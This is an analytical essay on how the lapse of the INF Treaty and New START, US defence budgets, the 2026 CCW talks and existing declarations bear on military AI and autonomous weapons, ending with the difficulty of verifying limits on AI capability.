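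Both have done so. The American LUCAS drone, which is launched from a catapult or a rail, has a range of more than 400 nautical miles (about 740 kilometres), according to FlightGlobal. Russia makes the Geran, its version of Iran's Shahed drone, and a single factory produces as many as 5,500 a month. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces the spread of the design since 2019, when Houthi fighters first used it against Saudi Arabia. A growing number of armed forces, including the American military, have copied it.

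The end of the INF Treaty also allowed the US to pursue autonomous launchers for land-based Tomahawk missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that the US Army announced its interest in four prototypes of such a launcher in June 2025. The treaty would have banned this launcher with or without a driver.

The treaty might not have kept these weapons off the battlefield even if it had survived. Russia was already violating it with the 9M729 cruise missile, and probably would not have given up useful drones during a major war. The United States could have launched similar drones from ships or aircraft. Designers might have made them reusable, which would have put them outside the American definition. FlightGlobal describes LUCAS as able to land by itself, and The War Zone notes that some drones of this kind can fly again. The treaty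 also never applied to China, or to any autonomous weapon with a range of less than 500 kilometres.

### Did military AI speed up after New START expired?

New START could have affected military AI without regulating it. If the treaty slowed military AI, for example by making rivals feel secure enough to arm more slowly, AI programmes should have sped up after it expired in February 2026. If it instead shifted money from missiles into AI, some of that money should have moved back to missiles. The American record allows a rough test of both ideas.

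| Date | American decision or event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Strategy for connecting sensors and commanders with the help of AI |
| June 2025 | Request for $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| Late 2025 | Launch of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
| 7 January 2026 | Trump calls for a $1.5 trillion military budget |
| 9 January 2026 | New military AI strategy |
| 5 February 2026 | New START expires |
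| April 2026 | Request for $74.2 billion for drones, defences against them and other autonomous systems |

Most of these decisions came while the treaty was in force. The 2022 strategy, which Fujimoto and Benz describe, uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of its five priorities was to connect nuclear command systems to the wider network. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reported that the June 2025 budget was the first to give autonomy its own section.

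The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, published its AI strategy in January 2026, less than a month before the treaty expired. The strategy aims to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists the strategy's main instruments, including seven "Pace-Setting Projects", orders to open up the department's data, and more computing power. The department also plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

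The largest jump in planned spending did come after the expiry. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Together these amounts are about five and a half times the June 2025 figure, although the two budgets may not cover the same things. Most of the increase would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

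But the plans behind this jump were made before New START expired. Trimble dates the group's launch to late 2025 in *Pentagon’s Little-known DAWG Fetches $54.6B In Spending Plan*. The group replaced Replicator, an earlier drone initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Trump had also announced the much larger military budget four weeks before the treaty expired.

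American officials gave other reasons for the spending. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) cited air and missile threats and China's military build-up. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the AI strategy as describing a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". The Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) links the 2027 request to the drones and air defences that the United States used in its war with Iran.

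The timing test has a weakness because New START's end date was public years in advance. Officials who expected a more dangerous world after February 2026 could have started preparing in 2025. The 2027 budget overview does not mention the treaty, but governments do not always state all their reasons. The dates make it unlikely that the expiry caused the increase, but they do not rule out a small contribution.

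The 2027 request also does not fit the opposite prediction, that money would move back from AI to nuclear weapons. It includes $71.4 billion for nuclear forces, slightly less than for drones and other autonomous systems. But the whole military budget would grow by about 42%, so the Pentagon did not have to choose between the two. A fixed budget would be a better test of whether nuclear weapons and AI compete for money.

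These figures also measure AI spending only loosely. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found that the earlier $13.4 billion included remotely operated systems, which may use little AI. The items explicitly labelled as AI are much smaller. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes requests for $500 million for the Pace-Setting Projects and $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are secret. It also includes funding for shared AI computing centres.

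The April figures are a funding request, so they show what the administration wanted two months after the treaty expired, not how fast its programmes grew. The Congressional Research Service notes that the plans for drones, AI and missile defence rely partly on money that Congress would have to approve in separate legislation.

China and Russia do not publish a comparable breakdown, so we cannot run the same test on them. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that both are racing to add AI to their conventional forces and nuclear command systems, but gives no spending figures. New START never bound China, so its expiry removed no limits on the Chinese military. Russia was already launching thousands of Shahed-type drones at Ukraine while the treaty was in force.

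### Satellite images in place of inspections

Losing these treaties could also encourage military AI indirectly, by taking away information. Until 2020, American inspectors could count the warheads on Russian missiles. Supporters valued this monitoring for what it revealed about Russian forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). Without it, intelligence agencies have to learn more from satellites. If the satellites collect more images than analysts can examine, the agencies have a reason to buy AI to sort them.

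The expiry of New START may make it harder for each side to find the other's forces. Until the treaty expired, Article X prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding its forces in ways that impeded verification, apart from some existing practices at missile bases. If Russia now hides more of its forces, American analysts will need better tools to find them.

Any connection between the loss of inspections and the military's use of AI to analyse data is conjecture, although both are documented. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces described AI as "integral" to interpreting vast streams of data. The commander credited the Pentagon's AI-first policy, not the missing inspections. The Pentagon also began using AI to analyse drone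 video in 2017, when inspectors were still visiting Russian bases.

AI is also a poor substitute for inspectors in their most important task, counting the warheads inside a missile. It can help find a new silo in a satellite image, but no image of a closed missile shows how many warheads it holds. An agency that wanted this information would do better to recruit a spy or intercept messages, and AI might help with the interception.

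### Worst-case planning and faster decisions

If American officials plan for the worst case and assume that Russia has secretly added warheads, they may worry more about a surprise attack and want systems that detect one sooner and prepare a response faster. AI can combine data from many sensors more quickly than people can. Russia might then fear that its own decisions were too slow and buy similar systems.

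The Federation of American Scientists predicted part of this chain when it named AI among the forces likely to benefit from worst-case planning. The Pentagon's interest in speed is also well documented. In October 2024, sixteen months before New START expired, an earlier commander of American nuclear forces said that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage". This suggests that the military wanted faster systems before the limits on Russian warheads ended, although inspections had already stopped.

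The reasoning also has a gap, because extra warheads do not shorten a missile's flight time and so do not by themselves reduce the time available for a decision. Basing missiles closer to their targets does, so if the loss of a treaty has created pressure for faster warning systems, that treaty is more likely to be the INF Treaty. Its end allowed both countries to put intermediate-range missiles on land near their rivals. This is an inference, and none of the American budget documents of 2025 and 2026 cited above attributes an AI programme to such missiles.

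AI could be dangerous even without the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2026), a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the gravest risks may come from AI that changes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions. He is particularly concerned about conventional intelligence and command systems, whose output can influence a nuclear decision even if they are not connected to nuclear weapons.

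AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely, because a system that correctly identifies a false alarm gives leaders more time to think. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. The study lists greater confidence in warnings as one of three opportunities and new paths to nuclear escalation as one of three risks. It collects individual opinions and does not claim a consensus, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

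### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

AI could also make governments want more nuclear weapons, and without the treaty, they would be free to add them. Mobile missiles and submarines can survive a first strike because an enemy does not know where they are. AI might find them by combining satellite images, radar, underwater sensors and records of past movements. A country that feared this would have to protect its ability to retaliate.

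Invented numbers show why treaty limits matter here. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles with four warheads each, and its rival can find and destroy 90 of them. Ten missiles survive, with 40 warheads. If AI lets the rival destroy 95, only 20 warheads survive. To get back to 40, the country could put eight warheads on each missile:

100 × (1 − 0.95) × 8 = 40 surviving warheads

A country's total would rise from 400 warheads to 800, even though it only wanted to restore its old position. Under New START, a country already at the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would have had to remove 400 from other forces to add these. Now it can add them without removing any.

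The first step in this argument is the weakest, because no government has shown publicly that it can track a rival's mobile missiles or submarines well enough to plan such an attack. The experts in the NTI study listed new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces, but they were especially concerned about attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security. AI and large collections of personal data could make those attacks easier, and adding warheads would not protect against them.

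A government might still act out of fear before the technology works. It cannot test whether its submarines would survive a war, and it may prepare for what its rival could do in ten years. But it might respond by building decoys, moving its missiles more often or improving its communications, all of which New START allowed. The treaty would have blocked only responses that required more deployed weapons.

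### Golden Dome

The clearest link between a lapsed treaty and a programme likely to need AI is in missile defence, but it involves the ABM Treaty, which ended in 2002. Golden Dome, the missile defence system that Trump announced in January 2025, is meant to protect the whole United States and is planned to include interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty prohibited. The 2027 request includes $17.9 billion for the system, nearly all of which depends on the separate legislation.

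New START contained much less about defences. Its preamble acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons affect each other, and one clause stopped both countries from converting missile launchers to hold interceptors, or the reverse. Golden Dome does not depend on such conversions, so New START's expiry did not remove an important legal obstacle to it. Nor did the expiry start the programme, which Trump had announced more than a year earlier.

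The programme's design suggests that it needs AI. The Pentagon wants to link all the sensors and interceptors through one command system. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so a space-based interceptor meant to hit it in that time must receive a target and an order to fire very quickly. Some automation seems unavoidable, though it may be ordinary software that follows fixed rules.

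The expiry matters more for how Russia responds. If Russia expects Golden Dome to stop some of its warheads, it can now deploy more without breaking a treaty. It could also invest in weapons that fly around the defences or in AI that helps missiles avoid interceptors, but New START did not stop it from doing either. The expiry may even reduce Russia's incentive to rely on AI, since it can now legally add warheads instead. That is conjecture too, and Russia could add warheads and still invest in AI.

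### Fewer channels for experts

Both treaties created commissions where officials from the two sides could discuss technical problems. Under New START, either country could ask its commission to consider "a new kind of strategic offensive arm". The clause mattered in practice. In February 2019 General John Hyten, then commander of American nuclear forces, told senators that the two countries should expand the treaty to count new kinds of Russian nuclear weapons.

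According to the State Department's 2017 fact sheet, Russia had raised a complaint about armed drones in the INF Treaty's commission more than fifteen years earlier, and American officials had answered in detail. This shows that an arms control body could take up an unmanned weapon its founders had not specifically considered. It also shows the limits of such talks, because Russia was still making the same complaint years later. The commission did not meet between 2000 and 2016, and two further meetings in 2016 and 2017 did not resolve the disputes over compliance.

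New START's commission might have discussed AI, but that is conjecture. A nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo might have counted as a new kind of strategic weapon, but a program that recommends targets to a general would not have. Russia had already suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Neither commission included China, which would have to take part in any serious discussion of military AI.

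Some communication channels survived New START's expiry. The treaty's notifications went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which a separate agreement had set up in 1987. The expiry ended the duty to send those notifications but not the 1987 agreement, so the United States and Russia could still choose to use the centers to report an AI malfunction. However, their experts lost a regular reason to meet and learn how the other side described its weapons.

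### Could failed nuclear talks help agreement on AI?

Lost treaties might add to the dangers of military AI through all these routes. Perry World House made nearly the opposite case in November 2026. It doubts that governments can adapt Cold War arms control to three nuclear powers of similar standing, with serious disputes in several regions. But concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation, so agreements on AI in nuclear forces may have better prospects than further attempts to limit warheads, or than agreements on other uses of AI.

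The paper answers two common objections. The first is that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. Perry World House replies that how fast armed forces adopt AI matters more than how fast companies improve it. A military has to fit a new tool into its training, doctrine and routines, so an agreement could remain useful for years. The second objection is that private companies control the technology. Perry World House sees an advantage in this, because companies publish some of their standards and testing practices, and negotiators can refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

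There is some evidence for slow adoption. The Pentagon's head of research has complained that the department has historically made too little use of AI. Fujimoto and Benz also cite government auditors, who in 2025 urged the Pentagon to find a way to measure progress on the command network planned in 2022. But the 2026 strategy is meant to remove these delays. Shanahan said in September 2026 that advances during the previous year had made the risks worse. Once a military has connected its networks to commercial models, installing a new version may also take much less effort than installing the first.

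Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful about binding limits. Citing earlier work by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they warn that AI may change substantially while negotiators are still talking. They also note that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, such as the neutrons a warhead emits, and that inspectors have no equally reliable way to examine an AI system. Participants in a March workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly thought AI differed so fundamentally from nuclear weapons that managing it would need new frameworks.

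These doubts apply less to modest agreements. Fujimoto and Benz themselves recommend confidence-building measures, which need no verification. Arms Control Today proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" to prevent an AI system's actions from leading to nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) also calls for adapting existing methods of nuclear risk reduction to AI, but this, like the others, is still a proposal.

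Recent diplomacy gives some support to Perry World House's argument. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and their leaders reached an understanding on military AI in November, while the nuclear dialogue they promised still had no date. But AI may be an easier subject only because the governments have agreed to so little. A limit on AI that required either side to give up a real military advantage would face the same distrust that prevented a successor to New START.

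The failure of nuclear talks could therefore make AI the more promising subject for negotiation, but it would not make agreement on AI likely. Even if Perry World House's project succeeds, it would cover only a small part of military AI. Perry World House is looking for measures that reduce the risk of nuclear war, and a government could accept all of them while continuing to expand its use of AI in drones, cyber operations and conventional targeting.

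## What do present rules on military AI hold back, and where do they push effort?

Armed forces that use AI must follow the laws of war, which forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Many states must also decide whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) traces this duty to Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never joined the 1977 agreement, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. Governments carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish the results.

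Governments have also adopted several texts specifically on military AI or autonomous weapons:

| Text | Who accepted it | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | No | Nobody |
| Seoul summit text, 2024 | About 60 states, including the US but not China | No | Nobody |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The US and China | No | Nobody |
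| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | No | Nobody |
| A Coruña summit text, 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending, but not the US or China | No | Nobody |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | No | Nobody |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2012, revised 2023 | The US alone | On the Pentagon | Senior Pentagon officials |

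The American declaration has the broadest scope. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States described its ten measures as applying to the full range of military AI. But the measures were based on existing Pentagon policies (Breaking Defense, 2023), so the United States gave up little by proposing them. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* ranked the declaration's commitments among the weakest that any state had put forward in UN discussions. The declaration may have meant more change for smaller armed forces that had no AI policy.

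The two summit texts come from a series of meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. Support for the texts has shrunk. The United States endorsed the Seoul text but not the one agreed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement leaves both countries free to use AI in the warning systems and intelligence analysis that inform that decision, where Shanahan saw some of the gravest risks. Neither government was known to be planning to hand the decision to a machine, so the promise probably did little to constrain them.

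After meeting Xi in Shenzhen two years later, Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters. As reported, the remark did not commit either country to any particular guardrail, and it adds little to the two countries' understanding that AI should not launch major strikes on its own.

Directive 3000.09 is the only text in the table that gives officials the power to stop a weapon. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can waive the reviews in an urgent case or rewrite the directive.

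### What happened in Geneva

Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can add protocols on particular weapons. At their 2023 meeting, they told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and the experts and their Dutch chair revised a text for almost three years. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later.

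The experts' talks ended in September 2026 with nearly 130 countries agreeing on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's review conference, from 16 to 20 November, was then due to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

Supporters of negotiations on AI weapons proposed two timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans and the UN vote of 29 October, in which 163 countries called for negotiations on "an instrument". The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus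 and North Korea. The United States had voted for the first UN resolution on these weapons in 2023.

That vote overstates support for a treaty, because an instrument can be voluntary. Jurist reports that campaigners at the conference counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding text, which is still a large majority of the convention's 128 members.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It had used procedure this way before, when a dispute over observers prevented the convention's 2024 meeting from taking place formally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In August 2026 Russia let the experts' session go ahead on the understanding that observers would make no accusations against member states, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

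The proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 had majority backing early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows its wording through the closed meetings:

1. By Thursday evening every operative part was in brackets, which mark disputed text. Delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain.
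3. During the night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. the first had become "elaborate" and the second had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said informally, including a report that the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. But the final wording matches other accounts, and it leaves the instrument's legal force undecided until the experts finish in 2028.

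### How one state could stop the rest

The consensus rule gives every member a veto, which is most useful to a state that is content with no agreement. Russia wanted no treaty, so it lost little by refusing each draft. The majority wanted to keep the talks alive. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the conference that leaving empty-handed would be terrible for the world (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). A government with that view will usually accept a weaker text over none, so Russia could keep asking for one.

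The United States also rejected binding rules, and could have used its own veto if Russia had given way. Events in Focus (2026) lists Israel, India, Australia and South Korea among the states that had blocked negotiations in earlier years.

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised it as an achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Under the new mandate, experts are to draft a whole instrument rather than only elements of one, as before, but any member can still keep that instrument from becoming law.

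Many campaigners now want governments to negotiate in another forum, as they did to produce the treaties that strictly banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could have strong terms and still leave the countries developing most of these weapons free to continue.

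### Why the objectors object

The United States gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November, which is quoted at length in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Washington argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that nobody has shown that they are inherently indiscriminate. It also argued that governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, so allies might fight under different rules. It proposed five more years of expert work on a voluntary text.

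The American paper's most important argument is that autonomous functions can reduce the danger weapons pose to civilians. This is plausible in some cases, for instance if a missile can recognise that a bus has driven into its path and turn away. But the same software could make the same mistake in hundreds of weapons at once. Whether autonomy helps civilians overall depends on error rates in real fighting, which armed forces rarely publish.

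American officials also objected to a treaty in 2023, fearing that it would put countries that complied with it at a disadvantage. Russia's breach of the INF Treaty gives this fear some support, and autonomy would be harder to monitor than a missile's range. Russia argued that existing law is enough and that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests.

Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote existing law to govern human decisions. Human Rights Watch has warned that autonomous weapons could misidentify targets and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible when an attack goes wrong. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately predict or control. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

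The two sides disagree about the word "control." Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a 2025 exchange in which the United States resisted the term as subjective, because each state could apply it according to its own policies. Austria answered that existing law links control to the predictability of a weapon's effects, and that a new technology may need a new concept. The choice of word affects what a treaty would leave unrestricted. A rule that requires only a human decision is easier to satisfy, and easier to evade, than one that also requires the person deciding to have enough time and information.

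### Approval in seconds

If states banned autonomous weapons, the simplest legal substitute would be a system in which software finds the targets and a person approves them. An officer can approve three targets an hour by spending 20 minutes checking each one, or 180 by spending 20 seconds. Both would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval, so such a rule would give armies an incentive to improve the software and shorten the check.

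The war in Gaza suggests how close this substitute can come to autonomy. In 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

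Lavender shows that a substitute for autonomous weapons exists, but not that a ban pushed effort toward it, because Israel had accepted no ban. Armies would want faster targeting even if autonomous weapons were unrestricted. Estimating how much investment in the substitute was displaced would require measuring the extra investment a ban caused, which can't be done without a ban.

Targeting software has nonetheless spread further than fully autonomous weapons. The Straits Times reported that armed forces had used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few places but were not yet widely used. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. A ban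 on weapons that choose their own targets would leave most of this technology legal.

A treaty could narrow the gap by setting a minimum time for each decision or requiring the officer to see evidence besides the software's recommendation. Inspectors would then need records of individual attacks to check compliance. Armies guard such records closely because they reveal sources and tactics, so it would be very hard to show inspectors enough without compromising security.

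### Defensive systems

A ship's crew may detect a missile less than a minute before it hits. Since around 1980, navies have therefore used guns that can automatically track and fire at incoming missiles, and few governments would sign a treaty that banned them. A treaty that exempted defensive weapons would let armies legally develop sensors, recognition software and systems that quickly decide when to fire.

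Directive 3000.09 already creates an incentive of this kind. It exempts some human-supervised systems from senior review if they protect bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so a programme manager who wants to avoid two rounds of high-level approval has a reason to design a system that fits the exemption. This is an inference from the rule, and the Pentagon may have chosen the exemption simply because it had used such defences safely for decades.

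Even a purely defensive system with human supervisors can create the danger that a ban on autonomous weapons is meant to prevent. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. In both cases the system misidentified the aircraft as a missile, and the crew had very little time to question the identification.

Interceptor drones may make the distinction between defence and attack harder to maintain. Ukraine uses them against Russia's attack drones, and some home in on the target by themselves after launch. Unlike a gun fixed to a ship, an interceptor drone can cross a border. To use it against ground targets, its makers would have to retrain it to recognise trucks instead of aircraft, which is much less work than inventing a new weapon.

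Türk's proposed ban would permit less than a general exemption for defence would. It would apply to any autonomous weapon that targets people "by design or in practice". An interceptor that hits only unmanned drones would stay legal, but a system designed to attack vehicles might not, because vehicles usually have people in them.

### Autonomy that can be switched on later

An army can also obey a rule on human control today while preparing to abandon it. It can buy drones with the cameras, processors and recognition software needed to attack without human approval, but require an operator to approve each attack. In a war, it could remove that step by changing settings or updating the software. This option is attractive if a government doubts that its rival will keep the rule. It also costs little, because an operator-controlled drone needs most of the same parts.

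About a decade ago, for example, the South Korean company DoDAAM designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to fire automatically at people it detected. Customers worried that the gun might make a mistake and asked for a safeguard, so the company changed the turret to shoot only after an operator enters a password. No treaty required the change, and the turret can still find and follow a person.

Russian jamming gives Ukraine a reason to make its drones more autonomous, because a drone that needs constant instructions is useless once its radio link to the pilot is cut. Many Ukrainian drones now have software that keeps steering towards a target the pilot has already chosen. The next step is a drone that searches an area and chooses a target itself. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had already done this on a small scale. It may be impossible to tell the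 two kinds of drone apart from the outside.

Coe and Vaynman's model indicates how serious the problem could be. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the gain from having the forbidden weapon was 8, each attempt cost 0.2, and the expected punishment for cheating could not exceed 1.9 even if detection was certain. If each attempt succeeds with probability λ, the deal can hold only if:

−0.2 + 0.95 × λ × 8 ≤ 1.9

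This requires λ to be at most about 28%. A software switch would work almost every time, so λ would be close to 100% and the temptation would be 7.4. At that level, no amount of spying or satellite coverage could make the agreement safe.

The result changes if the forbidden mode is only slightly better than the legal one. With λ at 100%, the deal holds even if failed attempts are never detected, as long as the gain from cheating is below about 2.2. The gain might be that small in a conflict with reliable communications, where an operator can approve attacks almost as fast as the drone could launch them. The ban would survive easily there but restrain little. Under heavy jamming, the gain would be much larger, and so would the pressure to use the forbidden mode. The real values are unknown, but the model suggests that such a rule would be weakest in the conditions that Ukraine and Russia now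 face.

### Have unverified rules changed what armies build?

Several armed forces have changed or cancelled weapons because of rules that nobody checked, so the texts in the table may have some effect even without checks. The clearest cases, however, come from rules older than those on AI.

In September 1995, as members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) prepared to negotiate a ban, the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. In October the US Army cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser it had been about to buy, and CCW members adopted a protocol on blinding lasers that has no inspections. The timing strongly suggests that the new rule and the campaign behind it led to the cancellation.

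The protocol also redirected some effort. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so weapons that temporarily dazzle people remained legal. American soldiers later used them at checkpoints in Iraq to warn drivers who might otherwise have been shot. The substitute was less harmful than the banned weapon, so a treaty can redirect some effort and still reduce danger. But autonomous weapons may offer a much larger advantage than the modest one blinding lasers offered most armies.

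The British Brimstone missile is a closer parallel to military AI. The original version used its own radar to search for armoured vehicles after a pilot fired it into a chosen area. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to guide the strike, so the Royal Air Force had existing missiles modified to follow a laser that the crew pointed at the target. The rule changed the weapon without any foreign inspection. But the modified missile kept its radar mode, so the air force gained human control without losing the autonomous option.

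A third case is the United States, which never joined the 1997 ban on mines that explode when a person steps on or touches them. Its army still developed a replacement, Spider, in which a soldier watches the area and decides whether to detonate each charge. The original design included an override that would have let victims set off the charges, as with an ordinary mine. Campaigners and members of Congress objected, and the army dropped the override. The norm against such mines helped bring about its removal and keep a human in the decision, even though the ban did not legally bind the United States.

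Someone had the power to enforce each of these rules. Commanders could punish a pilot for breaking the rules of engagement, and Congress could refuse to fund Spider. The American directive works in a similar way. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (United States, 2018) argues that the policy helps ensure that weapons do what their commanders intend. Armies want this anyway, so they have a reason to follow the rule even when no rival is watching. For the same reason, the rule may hold back careless designs more than effective ones.

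The summit texts and the 2023 declaration have no comparable enforcement, but they could still influence a procurement officer or give a legislator a standard to quote. In 2019, after news reports about an American project to automate targeting on armoured vehicles, the army revised its notice to companies to state that Directive 3000.09 applied. The project continued. This suggests that officials care about appearing to follow such a policy, but it does not show that they gave anything up because of it.

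States may leave even a binding treaty when they fear an enemy. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Most of them had destroyed their stocks years earlier, so the treaty had restrained them in peacetime. It also required them to give six months' notice, which gave other governments, including Russia's, time to respond. The declaration on military AI does not require any notice from a state that stops following it.

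## Could a limit on AI capability be verified, and what would it leave open?

The rules in force restrict how armed forces use AI. Some researchers want governments to limit how capable AI can become, by capping the compute (chips and processing time) that anyone may use to train a model. Such a cap would affect military AI indirectly, because armed forces increasingly adapt commercial models. No treaty includes a compute cap, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might check compliance with one.

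### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited missiles but not drones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology matter. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, a treaty needs closer monitoring. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors checking one weapon will learn about many others, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

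States can often manage one of these problems. Nuclear treaties need inspectors because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, but inspecting such a plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, not that they would learn how to defeat the army. Inspecting warships would reveal more, since navies and merchants use ships for many purposes. But battleships are easy to tell apart from other ships, so rivals could limit them without inspections.

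When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections could expose other secrets, it falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. The United States refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions might reveal too much about American satellites. Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970. The only agreement they count for any of the five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

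AI does badly on both scales because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is spreading through armed forces and civilian industry at once. A model that summarises contracts can also summarise intercepted messages, and any sign of a military purpose would be deep in its code. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

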